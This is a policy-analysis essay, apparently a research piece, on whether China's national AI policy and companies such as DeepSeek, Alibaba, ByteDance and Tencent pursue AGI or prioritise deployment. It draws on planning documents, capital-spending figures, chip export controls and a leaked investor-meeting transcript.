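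The State Council's document of August 2025 supplied the missing plan. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". A country could meet the first two targets with the models it already had.

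Jamestown nevertheless writes of "AGI-linked targets" and says that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but these labels are Jamestown's own. For example, the State Council wanted "AI-native enterprises", and Jamestown adds that they operate in a way "rooted in general intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, found that no major national policy document used the Chinese term for AGI between the Politburo statement of 2023 and March 2026, a period that includes AI Plus.

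AI Plus calls for some frontier research, notably large models for science and new, AI-driven ways of doing research. So even this document, the most application-focused of the series, isn't entirely "application-first". But its wording clearly supports the Sceptic on AGI.

### The Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, includes a clause about exploring paths towards 通用人工智能 (usually translated as "artificial general intelligence"). The clause follows a call for innovation in agents, embodied and swarm intelligence, and models that combine text with other media. Such a clause counts for more in a five-year plan than it did in 2017.

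The clause is also very cautious. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* takes "exploring" as a sign that the national government either isn't convinced that scaling up models is the only route or doesn't want to tie its strategy to a contested idea. The city of Beijing used nearly the same Chinese words in 2023, when it wanted to explore new paths through robots and brain-like systems. If the planners had that precedent in mind, the clause means real AGI research, but with several approaches and no deadline.

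The rest of the plan points towards deployment. AI Safety in China counted 30 mentions of AI in it and found that many of the phrases came almost verbatim from AI Plus. It also noted that the previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, while the new one is about productive use. This doesn't fit well with Jamestown's account, in which AGI rises steadily from a distant prospect to a national goal.

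Some reports made the plan sound more urgent. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) linked the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" with leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But Trivium describes the measures as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the fields that need "decisive breakthroughs" include chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, but not AGI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati had expected the planners to bet heavily on systems such as robots and humanoids, while arguing that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, a view that officials can evidently hold without having AGI in mind.

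The Five-Year Plan is the national document that best supports the two-pillar view, because AGI is now an official goal, though the plan doesn't make it a top priority.

### Central statements since March 2026

The strongest statement in support of Jamestown's view came from a State Council meeting on June 29. *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (Wei, 2026) reports that the meeting called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and for support for companies' basic research and "frontier exploration". It mentions AI Plus immediately afterwards. These priorities closely match the two pillars, and the Sceptic's 1,024-chip projects no longer represent what Beijing wants to build. But very large clusters can serve customers as well as train models, and the account of the meeting doesn't mention AGI.

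The emphasis varied over the following weeks. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Xi announced help for developing countries that want to build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). On July 30 the Politburo called for AI Plus and new forms of the "intelligent economy", according to Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026). At about the same time, the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, listed independent innovation and basic research first among its AI tasks and application second, as CCTV News' *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026) reported.

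In October the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions, a document of the highest rank, on "new quality productive forces", the official phrase for growth based on technology. The text, published in Xinhua's *受权发布丨中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), has an item on AI whose title calls for implementing AI Plus in full. The item calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, but also for smart cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. A separate item names the industries of the future, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence. AGI appears in neither item. Too much shouldn't be made of the omission, because the document was about productivity. Still, seven months after the Five-Year Plan, the AGI clause had not become a slogan that officials repeat everywhere.

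A week later, on October 16, Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on AI Plus, which concluded that practical application should drive technical innovation, according to *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (Zhu, 2026). The planning agency described a virtuous circle in which innovation leads to applications and applications stimulate innovation. Johnson's claim that the two support each other is therefore official doctrine, although the State Council emphasised application as the driver.

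Jamestown had forecast more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents. It was right about computing power. Zhu reports that the industry ministry wants China's AI computing capacity to grow more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030. Three agencies also issued guidance on agents in May 2026. But none of these central texts sets a target for how capable a Chinese model should be, the target one would most expect from a government trying to reach AGI.

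On November 16 *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This statement may matter most for the Sceptic's case. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on such risks in such an authoritative outlet. The translation is again uncertain, because some Chinese readers read the phrase more loosely as a burst of intelligence. The article may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown.

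In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer argued that people who fear AGI must believe it is possible, but could only point to worried "thought leaders". *Qiushi* is much closer to the leadership, and its warning makes it harder to argue that AI beyond human control is a foreign idea that nobody in the party takes seriously. But fear is a poor guide to intentions, because a frightened government might try to build AGI first or try to keep everyone from building it. *Qiushi* did not choose between these responses.

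### Does the state direct all of this?

Jamestown also claims that Beijing has joined frontier research and deployment in a "single, state-directed project". Its evidence about companies is mostly that their plans fit the government's. Alibaba wants Qwen to become an open "Android for the AI era", while Beijing wants more data processing and model services. The investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor to start an AGI venture, which Jamestown interprets as private capital moving to match the party's priorities. But Alibaba and Shanda had commercial reasons for these decisions, and companies in a country with no AI policy would have such reasons too.

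*China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) gives a different account, based on an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans electricity, data centres, chips and the training of engineers together. Companies then compete using these resources, and provinces and cities compete to attract them. Singer and Sheehan describe local governments that rush to buy and promote AI partly to impress their superiors. These local incentives explain the AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui at least as well as a central plan does.

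State finance is spread just as widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, which ChinaTalk's Believer cites as proof of commitment. The Sceptic replies that the money is also for robots, drones and other low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks dislike speculative research. The Believer answers that the bank named computing centres as a priority, but nobody in the debate could say how much would reach a laboratory working on AGI.

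Officials do closely guard at least one such laboratory. According to Singer and Sheehan, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors in 2025 and told headhunters not to recruit its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. The state was protecting DeepSeek's knowledge and people as national assets. But DeepSeek had declared AGI its goal in 2024, before any of this happened, and its funding came from a hedge fund.

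## The view that chips and capital, more than aims, separate the two

DeepSeek publishes its models, charges little for them and puts much of its research into saving computation, which OpenAI mostly doesn't do. Supporters of this view think OpenAI would behave much the same way if it had DeepSeek's budget and couldn't buy the best chips because of export controls. They think laboratories in both countries want larger and more capable models, and that Chinese companies make cheap, open and efficient AI because they are short of chips and money rather than because they prefer it.

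There is clear evidence that Chinese developers want larger models. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported in June that they were moving quickly from models with billions of parameters to models with more than a trillion. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper that ran the story, passed a trillion in September 2025, and DeepSeek followed with V4 in April 2026. A company that only wanted cheap applications would have little reason to do this, since larger models usually cost more to train and run.

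### What the companies say is holding them back

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors during the company's first outside funding round that "our only gap with the United States is resources", above all computing power. In July, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) described a transcript of the meeting that the Chinese business outlet Yicai had obtained. Liang said DeepSeek often knew which direction to take and how to train the model, but had put some approaches aside because it lacked the computing power. He still believes in scaling, the idea that models keep improving as developers make them larger. He said DeepSeek had not found the limit, but "what stops us scaling is computing power", and it had chosen the size of its large model to fit its resources.

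DeepSeek had not replied to Yicai's request for confirmation when the story appeared. But *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Liang suspended the next funding round, frustrated that his remarks about Nvidia chips and the gap with America had become public. His reaction makes it very unlikely that the remarks were forged.

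Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to say that only resources hold DeepSeek back. The explanation is also flattering, because it implies that his researchers are as good as anyone's. At the same meeting, he said that money and resources were not the problem as long as the team stayed together. He was talking about what could destroy the company, so the two remarks don't quite contradict each other, but he seems to think DeepSeek can outlast the shortage.

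Tencent reported a similar limit in November. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that restrictions on advanced chips were an obstacle for every Chinese company, whether it built data centres or rented computing power abroad (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). He said the restrictions would hurt training and might delay Tencent's next model. This explanation also gives Tencent an excuse if the model is late. Chinese chips could handle inference for customers, he said, because Tencent's models were efficient enough.

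Lau's distinction may be the best argument for the third view. If Chinese chips are good enough to serve customers but there are too few advanced chips for training, Chinese companies will lean towards deployment even if they have the same aims as American companies.

### How large the spending gap is

A common comparison makes the gap in capital expenditure look larger than it is by setting one Chinese company against four American ones. Chan told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The four together would spend about 36 times as much as Alibaba, but each would spend an average of about $163 billion, or nine times as much. The comparison also leaves out ByteDance and Tencent.

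Alibaba's early 2025 pledge also understates what it spends now. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports capital expenditure of 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) puts the third-quarter figure at $7.5 billion. At the same exchange rate, the two quarters total about $17.6 billion, roughly what the pledge implied for a full year.

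The American companies' spending plans have grown too, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) collects the latest guidance from their October earnings reports. ByteDance is private and publishes no such guidance, but Bloomberg reported that it was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026, more than double the previous year's total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 (cited in 鞭牛士Bianews, *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款*, 2026). ByteDance declined to comment. Tencent's capital spending was 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year (东方财富网, *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期*, 2026).

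| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | company guidance |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | company guidance |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | company guidance |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | company guidance |
| ByteDance | $70 billion | press report, unconfirmed |
| Tencent | about $37 billion | nine months' spending, plus a fourth quarter like the third |
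| Alibaba | about $35 billion | twice its spending from April to September |

On these figures, the three Chinese companies will spend about $142 billion and the four American ones $720 billion to $740 billion. The fairer ratio is therefore about five to one in total, which is close to the Jefferies estimate of less than a fifth, and four to one per company. Half of the Chinese total depends on the ByteDance report, and the other two Chinese companies together would spend about a tenth as much as the four American ones.

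The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Tencent counts land and office parks, and Amazon's figure covers its shopping business as well as its cloud. The totals leave out what Chinese companies pay to rent computing power abroad.

Among the big cloud companies, at least, the two countries differ more in how much they invest than in their reasons for investing. The amount American companies spend is not a measure of their appetite for AGI. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' results, found none in Amazon's or Google's in October. Amazon defended its spending by forecasting that its cloud business would reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has similarly argued that computing power has to come before growth, and he expects the investment to pay for itself within three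 years.

### Money has become easier to find

In early 2025, a lack of capital seriously limited Chinese start-ups. ChinaTalk noted then that none of the major ones was valued above $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, whose valuation was unknown. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. By July 2026, DeepSeek had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), and the round that Liang suspended would have valued it at about $71 billion.

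The largest companies can raise much more. ByteDance sought to borrow $20 billion and raised $29.6 billion after banks offered more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI.

These sums are still modest compared with the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter alone. But lenders and investors are now willing to back Chinese AI, so a shortage of capital explains less about the big companies than it did in early 2025. It probably still explains a good deal about start-ups less famous than DeepSeek.

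### Chips are harder to get than money

The gap in computing power is probably wider than the five-to-one gap in spending, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips. Chan testified in April that American data centres were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that Chinese companies, particularly start-ups, had no access to computing power on the scale of their American competitors. Training a single very large model requires a great many chips working closely together, so the size of the largest sites matters more for frontier research than for serving customers.

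China's main difficulty is manufacturing chips, not supplying electricity. The country added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Chan told the committee. But export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The factories instead use an older generation of machines and build up each fine pattern in several passes, which ruins more chips and makes the good ones more expensive. Even so, Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, was planning 500,000. Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by linking large numbers of its chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

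Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the American commerce department's export-control agency announced a rule to close this route (BIS 2026). Its press release calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, though they also run ordinary chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre using advanced American chips now needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

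The rule took effect on November 19. That day Wu said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for computing power and its overall investment plan. If Alibaba then spends less than it had planned, that would be weak evidence that it had lost interest in AI, because it may be unable to buy the chips it wants.

### What scarcity explains, and what it doesn't

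Shortage explains the Chinese work on efficiency very well. It also largely explains distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of computing power that another company paid for.

According to Chan, Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide their origin. These are accusations by competitors, though three companies have made them. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only up to a point. He adds that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations, which American researchers recognise as such.

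A laboratory that distils another developer's model wants a better model than it could afford to train unaided, which fits the third view. But distillation isn't much evidence of a race to AGI. Copying a model's answers can bring a laboratory close to that model's performance, but to reach AGI first it would have to surpass its rivals. Distillation is at least as useful to a company that is content to stay slightly behind them.

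Low prices fit this view less well, since a shortage of chips should push prices up. That once happened at DeepSeek. Liang recalled that the company priced a new model high at launch because it feared more demand than it could handle, and later cut the price to a quarter. Scarcity may still contribute indirectly by encouraging efficient models, which make low prices possible, but competition among the many Chinese developers is a simpler explanation.

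Of these practices, releasing open weights is the hardest to explain by a shortage of chips or money. Meta had plenty of both, yet it published its Llama models, which Chan describes as once the industry standard for open models. Meta could give them away because its income came from advertising. A company that is behind also loses less by publishing, as some Chinese developers have found. Both explanations concern a company's position in the market, and neither requires a shortage of chips. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably remain open, so at least one Chinese founder doesn't treat openness as a temporary measure.

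### The million chips that nobody concentrated

The most serious objection to the third view comes from the Sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, who points out that China added a million or more AI chips in 2024. In theory, these were enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, but nobody built even one. Many of the small clusters that received the chips stood partly idle, which is hard to reconcile with a severe chip shortage. The Sceptic concludes that the real bottleneck was "belief in AGI", and that if Chinese investors had been convinced AGI was near, one of them would have paid to bring the chips together.

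The reply is that the chips had many owners, some of them competitors of DeepSeek and Moonshot. A laboratory that bought or rented 100,000 of them would still have had to make them work as one machine. Chips exchange results constantly during a large training run, so a slow connection between two buildings can hold them all up. Chips of different makes are also difficult to combine. A laboratory could therefore make little use of an idle cluster in another province.

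Liang complained of the same fragmentation, telling investors that China had rather too many companies building foundation models (the large general models on which others build applications), that this scattered the available resources, and that the number would have to shrink. A founder who wants AGI and believes in scaling could therefore see the chips being spread thin and be unable to stop it. The government might have been able to pool them, so the fact that it didn't is evidence about the government rather than about founders like him.

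This reply is convincing for start-ups, but less so for a company as rich as Tencent. Tencent's capital expenditure rose more than sixfold, from 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion a year later. Part of the increase reflects supply, since Tencent says it now gets far more work out of Chinese chips than it expected a year ago. It also says advance payments have been unusually high. Still, chip supply alone seems unlikely to have kept Tencent's spending so low in 2025. The Sceptic was probably right that some of China's largest companies lacked conviction at the time, though they may since have gained confidence in selling AI rather than a belief in AGI.

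### When Beijing turned chips away

Nvidia's H200 is older than its Blackwell chips but still strong by Chinese standards. When the United States relaxed its export controls on the H200, Chinese laboratories had a chance to ease the shortage Liang described. The Chinese government then limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers, so it is partly responsible for the shortage.

A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have had good reason to take every H200 it could get. Laboratories could have started training on them almost immediately, while a domestic chip industry needs years to catch up. Beijing evidently thought it could wait. This is strong evidence against a short-term sprint by the state, but not against a slower effort. The November rule, which tightened one control after Washington had loosened another, shows why even a government that wanted AGI might refuse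 to depend on American chips.

Beijing's decision to limit imports suggests that Chinese companies themselves wanted the chips, since a limit has an effect only if buyers want more than it allows. The decision doesn't show what they wanted them for. ByteDance, for example, could have used H200s to train a larger model or to answer more questions from users of its Doubao assistant.

Official preferences also affect what companies buy when they have a choice. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk and partly to "heed Beijing's call". Such purchases are a poor guide to what ByteDance would do without official influence.

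The third view holds up fairly well for the laboratories, which want more computing power than they can get, but the governments' aims help to determine how much they get. American officials restrict the supply because they want to stay ahead, and Chinese officials have restricted it further because they put the chip industry before the laboratories' next training runs. Liang expects this conflict to fade, and told investors that Chinese chips would be entirely usable within a year. Lau expects Chinese suppliers to catch up in the long run, but warns that Tencent's next model may be late.

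## What Chinese developers say and what they do

A chip shortage explains much of what Chinese developers leave undone, but each company still decides how to use the chips, staff and money it has. DeepSeek's decisions are the most informative because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has explained them at length, and because some would make little sense for a company that only wanted customers.

### What Liang told his investors

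DeepSeek aimed to build AGI before it needed outside investors. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, named the new organisation in May 2023 and said it would work on human-level AI and go beyond reproducing ChatGPT.

Three years later, Liang spent nearly four hours answering investors' questions online. He told them that DeepSeek had only one main goal, AGI, and that everything else was a by-product, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026).

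Liang applied this to DeepSeek's best commercial opportunity so far, the huge number of users it gained when its R1 model became famous in early 2025. He said the company didn't try to make money from them or to build a "super-app", an app like WeChat that people use for almost everything. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, and a bigger one further on to a watermelon. In the circulating transcript he adds that at one point DeepSeek didn't want to keep the chatbot running, but the users wouldn't leave. Businesses pay to use the models through a programming interface, which a few people maintain without sales staff or customer service.

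Liang also listed things DeepSeek wouldn't do. He called video generation a good business but said it had little to do with making models more intelligent. He said much the same was true, at least for now, of "world models", which simulate how an environment changes. He admitted that hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, bother users, but he regarded them as a product problem and not a priority.

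Liang wants assigned work to take up less than half of his employees' time. This work consists of tasks that need the whole company, such as releasing the V4 model, and managers assign everyone a part. In the rest of their time, employees can explore whatever they think is important, without targets. He calls this a lucky dip because anyone can try and nobody knows who will find something.

Liang wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could keep learning on the job, an ability he calls continual learning. He said today's models can already do better than people when given complete instructions and all the background, but this rarely happens at work. A new employee takes perhaps two months to learn the job, and after that knows who the boss means by "Xiao Wang". With a model, somebody has to explain each time who Wang is and where to look. Once models have continual learning, Liang expects them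 to help develop their own successors, and he expects capable robots only after that. He admitted that nobody had yet found a method for continual learning that works.

This plan affects what DeepSeek builds now. Liang wants each new model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI. He puts coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine. As Li notes in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026), coding agents could improve both the company's research and its products. So prioritising them is poor evidence of which matters more to DeepSeek, because a company that only wanted revenue might well make the same choice.

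Liang said he would put products first if he thought they offered the greatest return, but that AGI currently did, and he didn't claim to be giving up money for science. He could therefore change his priority if AGI began to look much further away. He doesn't describe a race with American laboratories, and he told investors that overtaking them across the board was unrealistic while they had so much more computing power.

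### Whether the transcript is reliable

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The main reason to believe it is that parts of it were reported before it became public. On June 18, more than a month before the transcript spread online, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who described an online meeting at which Liang repeatedly stressed AGI. According to this source, Liang said DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Liang's annoyance at the leak, which Stanciuc described, also suggests that the transcript is genuine.

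The text reads like uncorrected speech recognition. Its gist is more reliable than its wording, so a single phrase is weak evidence of Liang's aims. One investor asks about a coding agent reaching the level of "MILES" and "Office", which are probably Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an English version of the questions and answers, identifies "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software. In another answer, Liang seems to say that continual learning will come first and "general intelligence" afterwards. He probably said "embodied intelligence", because he describes the second job as exhausting and needing a lot of data, as he had described work on robots earlier in the meeting.

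Reports also disagree about when the meeting took place. Jiang's source puts it in May, but 林 places it in the period when DeepSeek was seeking a second round of investment and preparing to go public, which would mean June or July. In the transcript, Liang says that the last model release was probably at the end of April and the next would probably be at the end of June, which fits May or June and makes July unlikely. If he spoke in May, the second round may reflect a change of mind or a need that he hadn't foreseen. If he spoke later, he was already planning to raise more money when he told investors that DeepSeek was in no hurry to commercialise.

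### The terms of the first outside round

DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. 刘 reports that the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital each put in about 3 billion.

The terms were unusual. According to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, most investors had to put their money into partnerships that Liang manages, so they received no votes in DeepSeek. They can't sell for five years. In return they get confidential financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. The one exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly, with votes and without the five-year restriction. Liang's team also asked to check each investment fund's backers, to keep unknown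 investors out.

These terms are evidence of patience, because a founder who hoped to sell the company soon would have had no reason to put in 20 billion yuan of his own money or to turn away investors who wanted a quick exit. One investor who took part in the talks told 刘 that DeepSeek's abilities were among the best in the world, but stayed out because the company had disclosed too little about how it would make money, how investors could eventually sell, and other matters needed to judge the investment.

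The terms are weaker evidence about AGI, because a founder who only wanted to run a large, profitable AI company for many years could have asked for the same ones. Many founders of ordinary technology companies keep voting control. Liang also gave up less to get these terms than most people would have, since investors were competing to get in and the valuation had shot up within days. Jiang reports that the round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. By July the company was seeking new money at a valuation of 480 billion, which would have given Liang a paper gain of about a fifth.

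DeepSeek's decision not to chase consumers in 2025 is better evidence, because an AGI laboratory and an ordinary internet company would be most likely to differ on this choice. But DeepSeek may have avoided a contest that it would have struggled to fund. Liang said the company could have spent heavily to compete with ByteDance for users, but he also spoke of what he might have done "if" he had had a lot of money then, and the company was short of chips. Still, many companies in that position would have used their sudden fame to raise money, and DeepSeek waited more than a year to do so.

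The state fund's stake shows that the government wanted a say in the company, or at least close ties to it. The fund contributed about 2% of the round, too little to have made much difference to DeepSeek's plans. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", presumably meaning subsidies.

### Signs of a more ordinary company

Some of what Liang told investors fits badly with the picture of a laboratory where people follow their curiosity. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing or grading examples for a model to learn from. He blamed the cost of high-quality labelling, which is no lower in China than in America. Labelling is a way to improve models, so it doesn't contradict the AGI aim. But Liang evidently hopes everyone gets half their time free, and he didn't say how often they do. He also said DeepSeek had to introduce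 formal departments, some with a hierarchy, because otherwise many things would not get done.

When an investor asked how he would balance AGI research with the demands of the stock market, Liang answered, in Momentum Works' translation, "we want it all". He said DeepSeek was unlike Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, because DeepSeek had to support itself financially. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. This differs from his remark about sesame seeds, though he was answering a different question.

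The company's later actions also point towards commerce:

- It has reportedly been preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies. 林 reported in July that it might apply by the end of 2026 and aimed to list in 2027.
- In October it was completing a second round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), having raised its target at least twice, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported.
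- Yicai reported in June that DeepSeek planned to double recruitment in every department.
- By September its sales were running at a rate of $1 billion a year, more than double the rate a few months earlier, and it had raised its prices.

Little can be inferred about priorities from the hiring plan, because recruiting twice as many people across the company keeps the balance between research and products roughly the same. The second round is also ambiguous, because Liang wants as many chips as he can get at a reasonable price, and chips are used both to train models and to serve paying customers.

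A stock market listing could matter more, since public shareholders tend to expect growth every quarter. For the moment, the five-year restriction limits that pressure. If it still applies after a listing, most of the first outside investors will be unable to sell until 2031. A listing would also help DeepSeek keep its team together, which Liang calls the company's only core interest. Employees received share options around the time of the first round, and options are worth more if the shares can eventually be sold.

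The price increase is the clearest departure from what Liang had said. At the investor meeting he said that DeepSeek could charge twice as much without losing much business, but chose not to because he wanted everyone to be able to afford its models. According to China Daily, he later told investors that higher prices had not driven customers away, which matched his prediction. Scarce chips may have been part of the reason for the increase, since a higher price is one way to limit demand.

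None of this shows that DeepSeek has given up on AGI, but its business is growing fast and Liang can less easily call it a sideline. His commitment to AGI is well supported, because he stated the aim before he needed investors, passed up a chance to build a consumer company, and brought in outside investors mostly on terms that left him free to continue. A consumer app with shopping and advertising would be a much stronger sign of a change than a listing, because Liang mocked that plan. He told investors that anyone who had worked out a commercial strategy six months earlier would have ended up with advertising and e-commerce, and that it would have been useless.

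### Alibaba

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, makes larger claims than Liang. At the company's Apsara conference in September 2025, he described a route to artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) lists three phases, which are general intelligence, autonomous action and systems that improve themselves. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI) would free people from 80% of routine work, while superintelligence would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). Wu sees AGI as a step towards superintelligence, as the headline of Zhang's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (2025) indicates.

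Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, Wu said the industry was entering a stage in which AGI was a reality and no longer just a concept, as Zhang reported in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025). Liang would disagree, since he thinks today's models lack an essential part of AGI. But if Wu is right, Alibaba doesn't have to choose between pursuing AGI and deploying AI, because deploying today's agents is already part of the AGI stage.

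Wu runs Alibaba's cloud division as well as the whole group, and his account of the future is also an argument for buying cloud computing. In the same September speech he called large models the next operating system and a "super AI cloud" the next computer. He predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, and planned for Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) also reports the comparison of Qwen with Android. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from the services that run on it. Alibaba can likewise hope that people who build on Qwen will rent its computers.

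Alibaba's conduct fits this business well. It sells computing power and puts its shopping and other consumer services into the Qwen app. In May 2026 it announced an upgrade of its chips, cloud and models for AI agents. By then, more than 400 outside customers in 20 industries, including carmakers and financial companies, had deployed its chips, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* (2026). A company that put superintelligence first might have kept more of those chips for its own researchers, although chips that run finished models well aren't always good for training new ones.

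*Alibaba Cloud's Path to AI Native*, by Forrester, a firm that advises corporate technology buyers, calls superintelligence a possibly distant goal and Alibaba's approach to the cloud practical. That seems fair. Alibaba trains very large models, and Wu may well believe his forecasts, but everything the company has done so far to pursue superintelligence is something a growing cloud business would also want to do. It pursues both aims, and where any priority is visible, the cloud business comes first.

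### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance's leaders say much less about AGI in public. But in January 2025 the company created Seed Edge, a group within its Seed research unit, for long and uncertain research projects on AGI. ByteDance could have improved its chatbot without such a group, which suggests that it wants more than a better chatbot, though the group may use only a small share of the company's chips.

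ByteDance also does most of what Liang declined to do. It has built Doubao into a large consumer assistant and put it into a phone. Liang used ByteDance as his example of what DeepSeek was not trying to become. ByteDance's reported capital spending for 2026 is about as large as Tencent's and Alibaba's combined, which would be enough for both serious frontier research and a huge consumer business. Outsiders can see that it does both, but ByteDance doesn't publish how it divides its computing power between them, so they can't tell which it would protect in a shortage.

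Tencent's leaders play down the importance of being first in AI. Its founder, Pony Ma, told shareholders in 2023 that in an industrial revolution, bringing out the light bulb a month earlier doesn't matter much over the long run. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also sounds relaxed about coming second, but Tencent hired him from OpenAI, which shows that it wants strong models of its own.

Tencent's thinking is clearer from its investment in DeepSeek. It was the largest investor after Liang in the first round, although it got no votes and can't sell for five years, and it was among the largest again in October. Tencent has more than a billion WeChat users, so it can profit from a good model whoever trains it, and DeepSeek publishes its models anyway. Liang told investors that people had asked whether Tencent would take DeepSeek's users by running DeepSeek's model, but that this hadn't happened.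 For Tencent, paying another company to pursue AGI may be sensible insurance. It spent 10 billion yuan on the first round, equal to about 6% of its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026.

The two companies are often grouped together as internet giants that deploy AI, but only Tencent's leaders talk as if that were enough.

### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

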